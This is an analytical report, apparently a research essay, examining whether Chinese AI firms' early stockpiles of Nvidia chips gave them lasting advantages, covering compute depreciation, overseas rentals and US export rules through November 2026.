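Of these five companies, only Moonshot was a latecomer. Kuaishou had a stock of A800s, which Lim says it used to train Kling. The three larger companies had been among Nvidia's main Chinese customers. A waiting list shows that demand exceeded the compute a company was willing or able to provide, which can happen whether it has 1,000 chips or 100,000.

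Demand was growing so quickly that even a large stock of chips could run short. Baidu's models processed about 250 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in May 2024 and 1 trillion in August, according to ChinaTalk, while ByteDance reported a tenfold increase over the same period.

China's AI computing centres used only about a third of their available chip-hours in the first half of 2024, according to one estimate in ChinaTalk's summary. Many of the companies and local governments that rushed to buy chips during the 2023 boom had neither a use for them nor the skills to run them. Some chips ended up in small data centres far from customers. Demand for training also fell because many companies had given up building their own large models.

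An early purchase was not always worth much. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba's cloud business, described "fake" clusters whose owners had 10,000 chips in total but only a few hundred or a few thousand in each data centre. These owners could not use all their chips together to train one large model. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s, but they were in one well-connected cluster.

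## How long a stock of chips remains an advantage

Even a well-connected cluster ages, and a firm with a fixed stock has to do everything on chips of about the same age. A firm with a continuing supply adds newer chips each year and moves the old ones to easier work. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had begun spacing out its infrastructure spending so that its chips would not all become obsolete at once, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Chinese firms could not spread out their A800 and H800 purchases this way because legal sales lasted less than a year.

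How quickly a stock of chips stops mattering depends mostly on what rivals can get later. Suppose an early buyer holds 30,000 H100 equivalents, a latecomer holds none, and each then adds 30,000 a year. The early buyer has twice as much compute after one year but only a third more after three. If the yearly additions also grow 2.5-fold each year, its lead after three years is 10 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the AI computing power sold worldwide each quarter is currently growing at that rate. But if the latecomer can't get any more compute, it never catches up, however old the early buyer's chips are.

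### The early purchases and later supply

Kok and colleagues reported that the Institute for Progress projected Chinese firms would be able to use about one million H100 equivalents in overseas data centres by the end of 2026. The projection was made before the US restricted such rentals in November, so the real figure may be lower. The table compares the projection with four purchases or holdings from earlier years.

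| Stock | Status of the figure | H100 equivalents by arithmetic | Share of one million | H100 equivalents by memory bandwidth | Share of one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s | Delivered | 3,150 | 0.3% | 4,600 | 0.5% |
| 40,000 A100s in all of China, early 2023 | Estimated | 12,600 | 1.3% | 24,000 | 2.4% |
| 100,000 A800s for four large firms, 2023 | Ordered, probably delivered | 31,500 | 3.2% | 61,000 | 6.1% |
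| 380,000 H20s, late January to 9 April 2025 | Delivered, estimated from Nvidia's revenue | 57,000 | 5.7% | 454,000 | 45% |

The arithmetic columns count an A100 as 0.315 of an H100, so the totals are slightly lower than with the rounded 0.32. The bandwidth columns divide each chip's memory bandwidth by the H100's, which is 3.35 TB/s according to Nvidia's data sheet. High-Flyer bought the plug-in A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, which Nvidia's A100 data sheet lists at about 1.56 TB/s. The other A100s and the A800s are assumed to match the 80-gigabyte server version, listed at 2.04 TB/s.

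Each of these stocks works out to less than 6 percent of the projected overseas capacity. High-Flyer's cluster put it among the five best-equipped companies in China, but a start-up that rented 1 percent of the overseas capacity in 2026 would have had three times as much compute.

Measuring memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed hardly changes the result for the A100s and A800s, but it raises the H20s' share from 5.7 to 45 percent. This comparison assumes that the chips abroad have about the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed as an H100, which is probably close enough. Blablová and Rahman's table lists Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip that Chinese firms rent abroad, at 2,500 TFLOPS and 8 TB/s. B300s with the arithmetic speed of one million H100s would therefore have the bandwidth of about 945,000 H100s.

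The larger share applies only to generating replies. For that work, the roughly 1.4 million H20s Nvidia had delivered by April 2025 had as much memory bandwidth as about 1.7 million H100s, more than all the capacity Chinese firms were expected to have abroad.

The Institute for Progress also estimated Chinese firms' total compute in 2026 at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, including Chinese-made, smuggled and rented chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). All the A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s that China had bought legally by 9 April 2025 come to roughly 380,000 H100 equivalents, or about 8 percent of that total. This share combines several rough estimates, but even if it were twice as high, more than four fifths of the country's compute would have come from later purchases or other sources. For the country as a whole, this strongly favours the continuing-access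 view. The evidence is weaker for any one firm, because an early buyer's share of old chips may be much higher than 8 percent.

### What erodes a stock

The growth of models matters most for training. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fleet of chips that could complete one of the largest training runs in 30 days would need 150 days for an equivalent run a year later, and about two years for one the year after that.

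Individual chips remain useful for much longer than this suggests. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) finds that developers have used recent generations of AI chips to train frontier models for about four years on average. At that rate, the H100 generation, released in 2022, would last through 2026, though IFP expects shorter periods because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. The two findings are compatible because the leading developers kept buying more of the same chips. By June 2025, Elon Musk's xAI had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in its Colossus data centre. A firm that could not add to its 2,048 H800s would fall behind xAI long before the H800 was out of date.

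However, a Chinese firm can stay ahead of its Chinese rivals without matching xAI. DeepSeek's final training run for V3, in late 2024, took about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could have done the same work in about 37 days using 16-bit numbers, if they had run equally close to their peak speed.

The estimate doubles to about 74 days if the H800 is assumed to use 8-bit numbers (FP8), which double its peak speed to 1,979 TFLOPS, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), a guide to running models on the H20. Nvidia's A100 data sheet lists no FP8 mode. Both estimates are optimistic because High-Flyer's plug-in cards were slower than server A100s and had less memory. Still, a three-year-old stock could probably have trained one of China's best models in a few months. A model that needed five times as much compute would have occupied the whole cluster for six months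 to a year, leaving no chips for experiments.

A stock of chips loses value as faster chips come out, because rivals can match it for less money. One B300 has the 16-bit speed of eight A100s. Epoch AI finds that the arithmetic speed a dollar buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a stock three years later for under a third of its original cost.

The H800 has aged better than the A100. IFP estimates that the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, offers 70 percent of the B300's training performance per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The H800 has less memory than the H200 but matches its arithmetic speed. In any case, cheaper foreign chips help a latecomer only if it can rent or smuggle them.

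Hardware failure seems to be a much smaller problem. According to the software engineer Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation*, a company newsletter, notes that Microsoft's cloud service kept several older Nvidia chips for seven to nine years after their launch. These companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, and a server can stay in service while its owner replaces failed parts.

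A Chinese firm has more trouble replacing chips it loses. If it lost 5 percent a year, a rate chosen for illustration, 10,000 A100s would shrink to about 8,100 in four years. That loss matters less than the growth in compute used for frontier training, which would be more than 600-fold over the same period at Epoch AI's rate.

Some evidence suggests that chips lose their economic value faster than they break. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its servers from six years to five in January 2025. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), an analysis from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, finds that H100 rental prices fell by about 70 percent, from a peak of over $8 an hour to around $2.50. It presents this as a sign of weak demand for older chips. But customers in that market could also get newer chips. US export controls kept most of those out of China,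 so an H800 could stay valuable for longer there.

Electricity costs are little reason to retire a stock of older chips. An A100 server chip uses about 2.7 times as much power as a B300 for the same arithmetic. Running 10,000 A100s at full power for a year would use about 35 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $2.8 million. About 1,250 B300s could do the same work with $1.1 million of electricity. But even if a B300 cost only $25,000, the low end of the H100's price, the new chips would cost over $31 million, and the electricity savings would take about 18 years to cover that. China also has room for old hardware. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's data centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, and 10,000 A100s draw 4 megawatts.

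Demand for inference can use up a stock's capacity faster than any of this. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, describes a typical AI chip as spending two years training large models, two years serving users who need fast replies, and two years on less urgent work. A firm with a continuing supply can move its older chips to less demanding work, but a firm with a fixed stock has to choose between training and serving users. Baidu's models handled four times as many tokens in August 2024 as in May. At that rate of growth, which no firm could sustain for long, a reserve of ten times a firm's current needs would last only five months.

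Pressure on chip supply has continued. ByteDance's Doubao now has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts Chinese demand in 2026 at more than five million AI chips, compared with 3.5 million supplied by Chinese makers. These totals mix fast and slow chips, so they are only a rough guide to the shortage.

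### What Baidu and Tencent expected

In November 2023, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that the company's chip reserve would let it keep improving Ernie for "the next one or two years". On a literal reading, the reserve would have run short between November 2024 and November 2025. *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu* (Fan, 2023) reports that Li also said inference needed less powerful chips and that the reserve, together with alternatives, would support many applications. He conceded that difficulty getting the best chips would eventually affect the pace of AI development in China.

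DatacenterDynamics reported that he again said "one or two years" on the next quarterly call, in early 2024. Giving the same estimate again made the implied end date three months later, which suggests the estimate was more a rough reassurance than a calculation. He added that Baidu's long-term plan assumed no access to leading-edge chips.

Later events did not really test his forecast, because the H20 went on sale between the two calls and Baidu never had to rely only on the chips it held in November 2023. But by mid-2024, Baidu was reportedly making some corporate customers wait. If the report was right, the reserve was not enough for all the inference its customers wanted, though Baidu could still have had plenty of chips for training Ernie.

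Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2023 that the company had enough H800s for at least another couple of generations of its Hunyuan model. Bloomberg reported that Tencent would save its best chips for training and use the rest for inference.

Eighteen months later, in May 2025, Lau gave a longer forecast, saying that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. One reason was that Tencent had kept buying chips. Its operating capital expenditure in the latest quarter was 26.4 billion yuan ($3.6 billion), almost four times as much as a year earlier, and it attributed the increase to GPUs and servers. Lau also said that Tencent was getting good results with smaller training clusters than American companies used. A firm can make its chips last for more generations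 by training smaller models, because a "generation" is not a fixed amount of compute.

By August 2025, the claim was narrower. Lau said Tencent had enough chips to train and keep upgrading its "existing models", and many options for inference (Li, 2025, *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*). He no longer mentioned future generations. This may just reflect the question he was answering, but he was speaking four months after the H20 restriction and could not say whether imports would resume.

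In November 2025 Lau said that Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use but that the shortage was slowing its cloud business. When chips were scarce, Tencent met its internal needs before renting any out. Sun reported that Tencent's capital expenditure fell to 13 billion yuan, down 24 percent from a year earlier and 32 percent from the previous quarter. Given Lau's comments on the cloud business, the fall more likely means that Tencent could not get the chips it wanted than that it did not want more.

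Tencent's stock was sufficient partly because the company gave Hunyuan priority over its cloud business. This reduced cloud revenue and shifted part of the shortage to cloud customers without chips of their own.

Lau's November 2023 forecast held in the limited sense that Tencent was still training new versions of Hunyuan two years later. But Tencent had bought many more chips by then, so we can't tell how long the original H800s would have lasted alone. By November 2026, Lau was warning that losing access to rented compute could delay a future generation of models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance, which had also bought heavily before the deadlines, seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If that is right, the three companies' domestic stocks were still useful in 2026, but no longer enough for the most demanding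 training.

### How a temporary stock could give a lasting lead

A firm might keep its lead after its chips have aged if it used them to gain something that lasts longer, most likely engineering experience, staff, money or earlier models.

There is good evidence that experience with a large cluster is valuable. 虎嗅网's *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, points out that training on thousands of chips depends on fast links and quick recovery from failures. High-Flyer's engineers had run such a cluster since 2021, so they were well prepared to make the H800 work despite its slower links.

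But this knowledge spreads. DeepSeek's engineers have published detailed accounts of their A100 cluster and their work on the H800. Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, did the same for its large H20 clusters in the LMSYS guide, including the settings it used to run a DeepSeek model. A latecomer can copy these methods once it has chips to use them on. Some of the experience also applies only to Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei has had to send teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training code to Huawei's software. Published methods leave out a lot of practical know-how, so early experience was probably of some value for years, but it doesn't seem to have kept others out.

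A large stock of chips may also help a firm recruit, but the evidence is thin. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, and Liang Wenfeng talked publicly about High-Flyer's 10,000 chips when DeepSeek was hiring, though it isn't clear how many people joined for that reason. At Tencent, a large stock was not enough to build the team the company wanted. Tencent claimed one of the largest chip inventories in China in 2023, but two years later its chairman, Pony Ma, said it was still upgrading the Hunyuan team, and Lau listed hiring among the recent improvements.

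An H100 rented out constantly at $8 an hour would earn about $70,000 a year, more than twice its purchase price. It would earn about $18,000 at the December 2025 rate of $2.10 that Princeton CITP cites. Chinese prices may have been different, but an owner with spare chips early in the boom was much more likely to recover their cost quickly. Tencent also used its AI systems to improve advertising and games, and credits them with some of its growth.

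It is harder to show that this money bought a lasting lead in compute. Baidu earned 656 million yuan ($91 million) from generative AI and foundation models in the last quarter of 2023, according to DatacenterDynamics. That would have paid for about 9,000 A800s at the old price of $10,000 each, but Nvidia could no longer sell them to Baidu. Tencent made a profit of 63 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from businesses that were already large before the chip boom, but it still could not get enough chips for its cloud customers. Firms could spend the revenue from their old chips on more compute only when some was available, such as the H20 in 2024 or rented compute abroad.

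A firm that trained good models early has better material for training later ones. For example, its earlier models can produce or check training data. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This takes less compute than reaching the same ability from scratch.

But its rivals may be able to use the same material. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and a latecomer can also learn from foreign models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's best models on a large scale, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. The US government was considering new restrictions at the time, and Beijing has rejected the broader charge that Chinese developers maliciously distil American models.

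ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress considers distillation one of the main reasons Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind American ones, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute for training. If that much extra compute gives American firms a lead of about half a year, the much smaller differences between Chinese firms' early chip stocks are unlikely to have given any of them a lead in models that lasted for years.

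An early stock of chips seems most likely to have had lasting effects by giving a firm's engineers experience. DeepSeek is the clearest example, although it still had to find new chips.

### How far efficiency gains stretch a stock

Lau told investors in May 2025 that doubling inference efficiency would amount to doubling the number of GPUs. This is right for a fixed amount of work, and gains of that size are realistic. The research firm Alpine Macro argues, in a note summarised by Fortune (2025), that software written for new chips often speeds up old ones too, including the A100.

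The H20 illustrates how long a stock of chips can stay useful for inference. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running a large 2026 model on H20s, with a separately tuned set-up for each kind of request. The high-volume set-up generated 4,670 tokens a second per server. At that speed, 380,000 H20s, with eight to a server, could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. The real number would be far lower, because the servers also read prompts and demand varies during the day, but even a tenth of that total would be almost twice what Baidu's models handled daily in August 2024.

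Efficiency gains help less with training. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the compute used for frontier models doubles every 5.2 months, so a firm that doubles its training efficiency keeps pace for only about five months. To keep up for two years with the same chips, it would need a 25-fold improvement. Firms can combine methods such as FP8, distillation and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. According to the 虎嗅网 article, these methods reduce the need for hardware but can't replace it.

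Most of these improvements are also available to rivals. If an early buyer and a latecomer both double their efficiency, both can do more with their chips, but the ratio between them stays the same. Some methods help firms with newer chips more. FP8 doubled the peak speed of an H800 but did not speed up arithmetic on High-Flyer's A100s, so each A100 went from about a third of an H800's peak speed to less than a sixth.

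## How early buyers and latecomers stood by the end of 2026

By December 2026, the highest-scoring AI model that anyone could download came from Moonshot, a start-up with no known early stock of Nvidia chips. 01.AI, which stockpiled chips in 2023, had stopped training very large models almost two years earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among the largest buyers before the 2023 and 2025 deadlines, yet all three had come to depend partly on rented compute.

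| Firm | Nvidia chips bought before the deadlines | Later sources of compute | Models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Many. Tens of thousands of A800s ordered but only some delivered; a leading H20 buyer | China's largest Nvidia buyer in 2025; rented chips in Southeast Asia | Doubao, with 345 million monthly users |
| Alibaba | Many, number unknown | Rented chips in Southeast Asia | Qwen; downloadable versions rank behind Kimi K3.1 Pro |
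| Tencent | Many, number unknown | More GPUs bought up to 2025; rented compute | Hunyuan; next generation may be delayed |
| Baidu | Enough for "one or two years" from late 2023, by its own account | Some training moved to Huawei chips | Ernie; no downloadable version ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | About 10,000 A100s delivered to High-Flyer; 3,000 to 10,000 H800s, estimated | Waiting more than a year for new domestic chips | V4.1-Flash, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro |
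| 01.AI | Enough for 18 months from November 2023, by its own account | Joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business | Gave up very large models in January 2025 |
| Moonshot | None known | Alibaba's cloud; rented Nvidia chips abroad | Kimi K3.1 Pro, first among downloadable models |
| Zhipu | None known | Computing services from other companies; on the Entity List since January 2025 | GLM 5.3, good enough for much paid coding work |
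| MiniMax | None known | Computing services from other companies | No downloadable model ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

"None known" is weaker than "none", because a firm can buy chips without telling anyone. The last column is only an indirect sign of how much compute a firm has.

### Latecomers caught up in models but not in compute

The evidence for Moonshot's lead comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares downloadable models with closed ones that are available only through a company's service. For each downloadable model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined benchmark from a company that tests AI models. The downloadable model's lag is the number of days between the two releases.

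On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor led the closed models with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights (its trained parameters) on 4 November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 when it came out in January 2025.

A latecomer using rented chips therefore got closer to the American frontier than DeepSeek had with chips that it or High-Flyer bought before they were restricted. The two releases were almost two years apart, and Raschka notes that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that failing to buy A100s and H800s in time kept a firm permanently behind.

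Other comparisons from 2026 gave similar results. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that at the October launch, Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on a different index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it also scored higher than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek had used "Flash" for the smaller version of its previous model, so this may not compare the two companies' flagships. However, Kimi also led Raschka's ranking, which covers downloadable models in general.

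Zhipu also did well without a known early stock of chips. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, judged Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic most of its money. Its claim that no one had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work is surely an exaggeration, given how many Chinese companies bought servers in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. Still, the two models it singled out for praise both came from latecomers.

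This evidence doesn't establish which Chinese firm has the best model overall. Raschka's chart tracks only the best closed model at each date, so it leaves out any weaker closed models from ByteDance or other Chinese firms.

The quality of a firm's downloadable models is a poor guide to how much compute it has. ByteDance could have many times as many chips as Moonshot and still have a weaker downloadable model, because it also uses its chips to serve Doubao's users and run its video apps. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, days after releasing Kimi K3, because demand had outrun its compute. The compute gap between Moonshot and the internet companies had probably not closed at all, but it no longer determined whose model was best, since Moonshot's was one of the strongest in China.

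### 01.AI gave up large models before its chips ran out

If early chip purchases explain the compute gap between Chinese AI firms, 01.AI should be the strongest example among the start-ups, because it had a stockpile in 2023 and Moonshot, as far as anyone knows, did not. Kai-Fu Lee told Bloomberg in November 2023 that 01.AI had borrowed from his investment firm, Sinovation Ventures, to pay for the chips. He estimated that they would last 18 months, or until about May 2025.

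The company used its chips to train competitive models. In October 2024 it released Yi-Lightning, which Lee said cost about $3 million to train and took about 2,000 GPUs for a month. That is about 1.4 million GPU-hours, half as many as the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, released two months later.

In January 2025, Lee told the Chinese outlet LatePost that 01.AI would no longer train very large models. The company set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, and much of its training team moved to Alibaba. Lee denied rumours that Alibaba was buying 01.AI and said the company would continue to work on applications and smaller, cheaper models. By March, 01.AI was selling businesses a platform built around DeepSeek's models.

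The decision came about four months before the chips were due to run out, so a lack of chips for current work probably did not force it. Lee's explanation was that a few large companies could afford to keep training ever larger models, while a start-up needed revenue. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, a leading training run in January 2025 needed about six and a half times as much compute as one in November 2023. To keep up, 01.AI would have needed many more chips than it had bought, and the money to pay for them.

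DeepSeek added to the pressure by giving away a model that was better than most of what Chinese start-ups were selling. After that, customers had little reason to pay 01.AI for a large model of its own.

This case is limited evidence. Start-ups fail or change direction for many reasons, and 01.AI might have done so even with five times as many chips. Lee also gave the size of the stock only in months. Eighteen months' supply for a small company could have been a few thousand chips, in which case 01.AI was never far ahead of the other start-ups. Still, early buying did not keep it ahead of Moonshot for even two years, and its most experienced engineers ended up at Alibaba, which also had the chips they needed.

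### How Moonshot got its compute

Moonshot seems to have obtained its first large supply of compute from an investor, Alibaba. In early 2024, Alibaba invested about $800 million for a stake of roughly 36 percent, and reportedly provided part of this as credit for its cloud services. Such credit could be worth more to a latecomer than the same amount in cash, because Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 in China but Alibaba already had some.

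Princeton CITP reported a US rental price of about $2.50 an hour for an H100. At that price, each $100 million of credit would pay for about 4,600 chips for a year, or over 14 times the chip-hours of V3's final run. Prices in China may well have been higher, and Alibaba has not said which chips Moonshot used, so the calculation is only a rough guide to scale.

The early-stock view assumes that early buyers kept most of their chips for themselves, but this deal is an exception. Moonshot got access to part of Alibaba's stock by selling Alibaba a third of the company. This was expensive and made Moonshot dependent on a firm whose models compete with its own, but it let Moonshot, a latecomer, train models without buying an H800.

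Alibaba's cloud stopped being enough for Moonshot. In July 2026, the US government said Moonshot had rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). This fits The Information's report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. US officials have also accused Moonshot of using smuggled or otherwise banned chips, and the company disputes documents describing one such arrangement, a rental of Nvidia B300 servers in China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The B300 is part of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's.

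Kimi K3 was also expensive to run. Franzen gives the size of K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of the same model, as 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy takes up 3,000 gigabytes and needs at least 38 H100s, without counting the memory for users' requests. DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs nine. Storing the parameters with fewer bits would reduce both numbers, but a start-up that trained such a model on rented chips still had to rent many more to serve it to customers.

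This probably explains why Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe by early November. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described talks about remote access to Nvidia chips there through neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about clusters for training.

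Releasing the weights also helped, because other companies could then run Kimi on their own chips. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts downloadable models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026 across all the models it offers. That is 40 times what Baidu's models handled daily two years earlier. A Chinese developer with few chips can therefore still have a widely used model. But it earns less from that use because customers pay the host, and it can't use the host's chips to train its next model.

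Moonshot depended on being able to rent compute at every stage. It had probably never had as much as ByteDance or Alibaba, but for about three years it had enough, at the right times, to train models that matched or beat those of firms with large stocks of chips.

### Chips that firms could not import in 2026

In 2026, a Chinese firm that preferred to own its chips had few good ones to buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January, putting into force the H200 policy announced the month before. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. Buyers still needed a licence, so this did not reopen the kind of buying window that existed for the A800 or the H20.

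Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China. According to Kok and colleagues, Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping them to China despite receiving some US licences. Citing a Reuters report of 5 November, they write that Beijing had also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, while urging firms to use Chinese chips.

Had that single shipment of 600,000 chips arrived, it would have added about 600,000 H100 equivalents, compared with about 380,000 from all the Nvidia chips bought before earlier US deadlines. A latecomer that received a tenth of the shipment would have had roughly six times as much compute as the most DeepSeek is thought to have held in H800s.

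Nvidia's weaker products were easier to get. Chinese firms reportedly bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs, which are designed for graphics but can run AI models. They are a poor replacement for data centre chips. Nvidia's current gaming cards have no NVLink connection, so they exchange data slowly, and its top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro at a byte per parameter would fill 94 such cards. The cards are more useful for running small models, which frees better chips for other work. Adding them to the roughly 1.4 million H20s delivered by April 2025 would therefore be misleading.

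The rule-design view fits this period less well than it fits 2023. The US loosened its policy in January, which should have led to large deliveries to rich firms. It mostly did not, because Beijing had its own reasons to keep the chips out, so a firm's access to Nvidia chips now depended on both governments.

### Renting abroad

Chinese firms therefore got much of their new compute by renting it. Sigrid Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of their AI compute, while the Institute for Progress' figures for 2026 imply 22 percent. By either estimate, renting abroad was a major source of compute, though not the main one. Customers and data centres rarely disclose these rentals, so both figures are uncertain, and neither shows how the capacity was divided between firms.

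Overseas capacity was also the fastest-growing source of compute. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected it to nearly triple to 2.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. That increase of 1.8 million is almost five times everything China bought legally before the April 2025 restriction.

Firms also had a legal reason to rent. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were delivered elsewhere. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this requirement dated from November 2023. A Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them.

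Renting abroad meant that latecomers did not need to have bought chips by a particular date. A start-up that raised money in 2025 could rent a B300, which it could never have bought in China and which has about two and a half times the arithmetic speed of the H800s that early buyers had rushed to get. But renting did not especially favour latecomers, because firms with large stocks at home also used foreign chips. Carnegie found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia, where they were competing for the same chips as Moonshot with much larger budgets.

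On 12 November 2026, four days before the US government announced its new rule, Chinese companies were again rushing to secure Nvidia chip capacity, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). The companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead Washington to restrict remote access. Some had contacted data centre operators about reserving capacity, and a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to do the same. Smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia.

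The sources mostly described enquiries and discussions, not signed contracts, and gave no quantities. The companies were trying to stockpile, as they had before earlier deadlines, but this time they sought access to chips they would not own.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced the rule on 16 November, although its press release bears the previous day's date. The stated aim in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) was to stop firms from circumventing the existing controls through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for artificial intelligence in its regulations.)

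The rule text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes two main changes for companies that rent out chips:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.
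- Exporters also need a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The first change also covers chips already abroad. A data centre needs a licence if it starts renting a significant volume of compute to Chinese customers after receiving its chips.

The threshold for a significant volume is a total processing performance of 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the text, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS introduced this measure in 2023. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, or at most 300 B300s. Data centres networked to work as a unit count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

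A cluster of 760 H100s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, a model from 2024, in about five months. But a firm that wanted to train a much larger model would need a cluster far over that limit. To keep a million H100 equivalents below it, Chinese firms would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unconnected data centres.

Under BIS's text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies before publication have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Press accounts described the timing differently. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately.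 Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences.

Buyers and operators had three days' notice of the new requirement, about as little as before the earlier restrictions. The 90-day period is longer but doesn't guarantee access, because BIS can refuse the licence. Morrison Foerster also describes BIS's position on the legality of earlier rentals as contestable, which gives operators reason to be cautious even with long-standing customers.

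The clearest difference between owning and renting was how much time a firm gained by acting early. Some owners gained three more years, while a renter gained about three months. When sales of the H800 ended, Tencent could keep using every H800 it had received. A firm that had reserved 10,000 B300s in Malaysia in early November had no such protection. If the chips were not yet running for it on 19 November, the reservation was of little use without a licence. If they were running, the firm might still lose them in February.

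The rule's requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows each user. This exception favours ByteDance and Alibaba, which run such systems on a huge scale, over Moonshot and MiniMax, which have no comparable business. ByteDance and Alibaba may be able to keep that work on chips abroad and use more of their chips in China for language models.

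### The first effects

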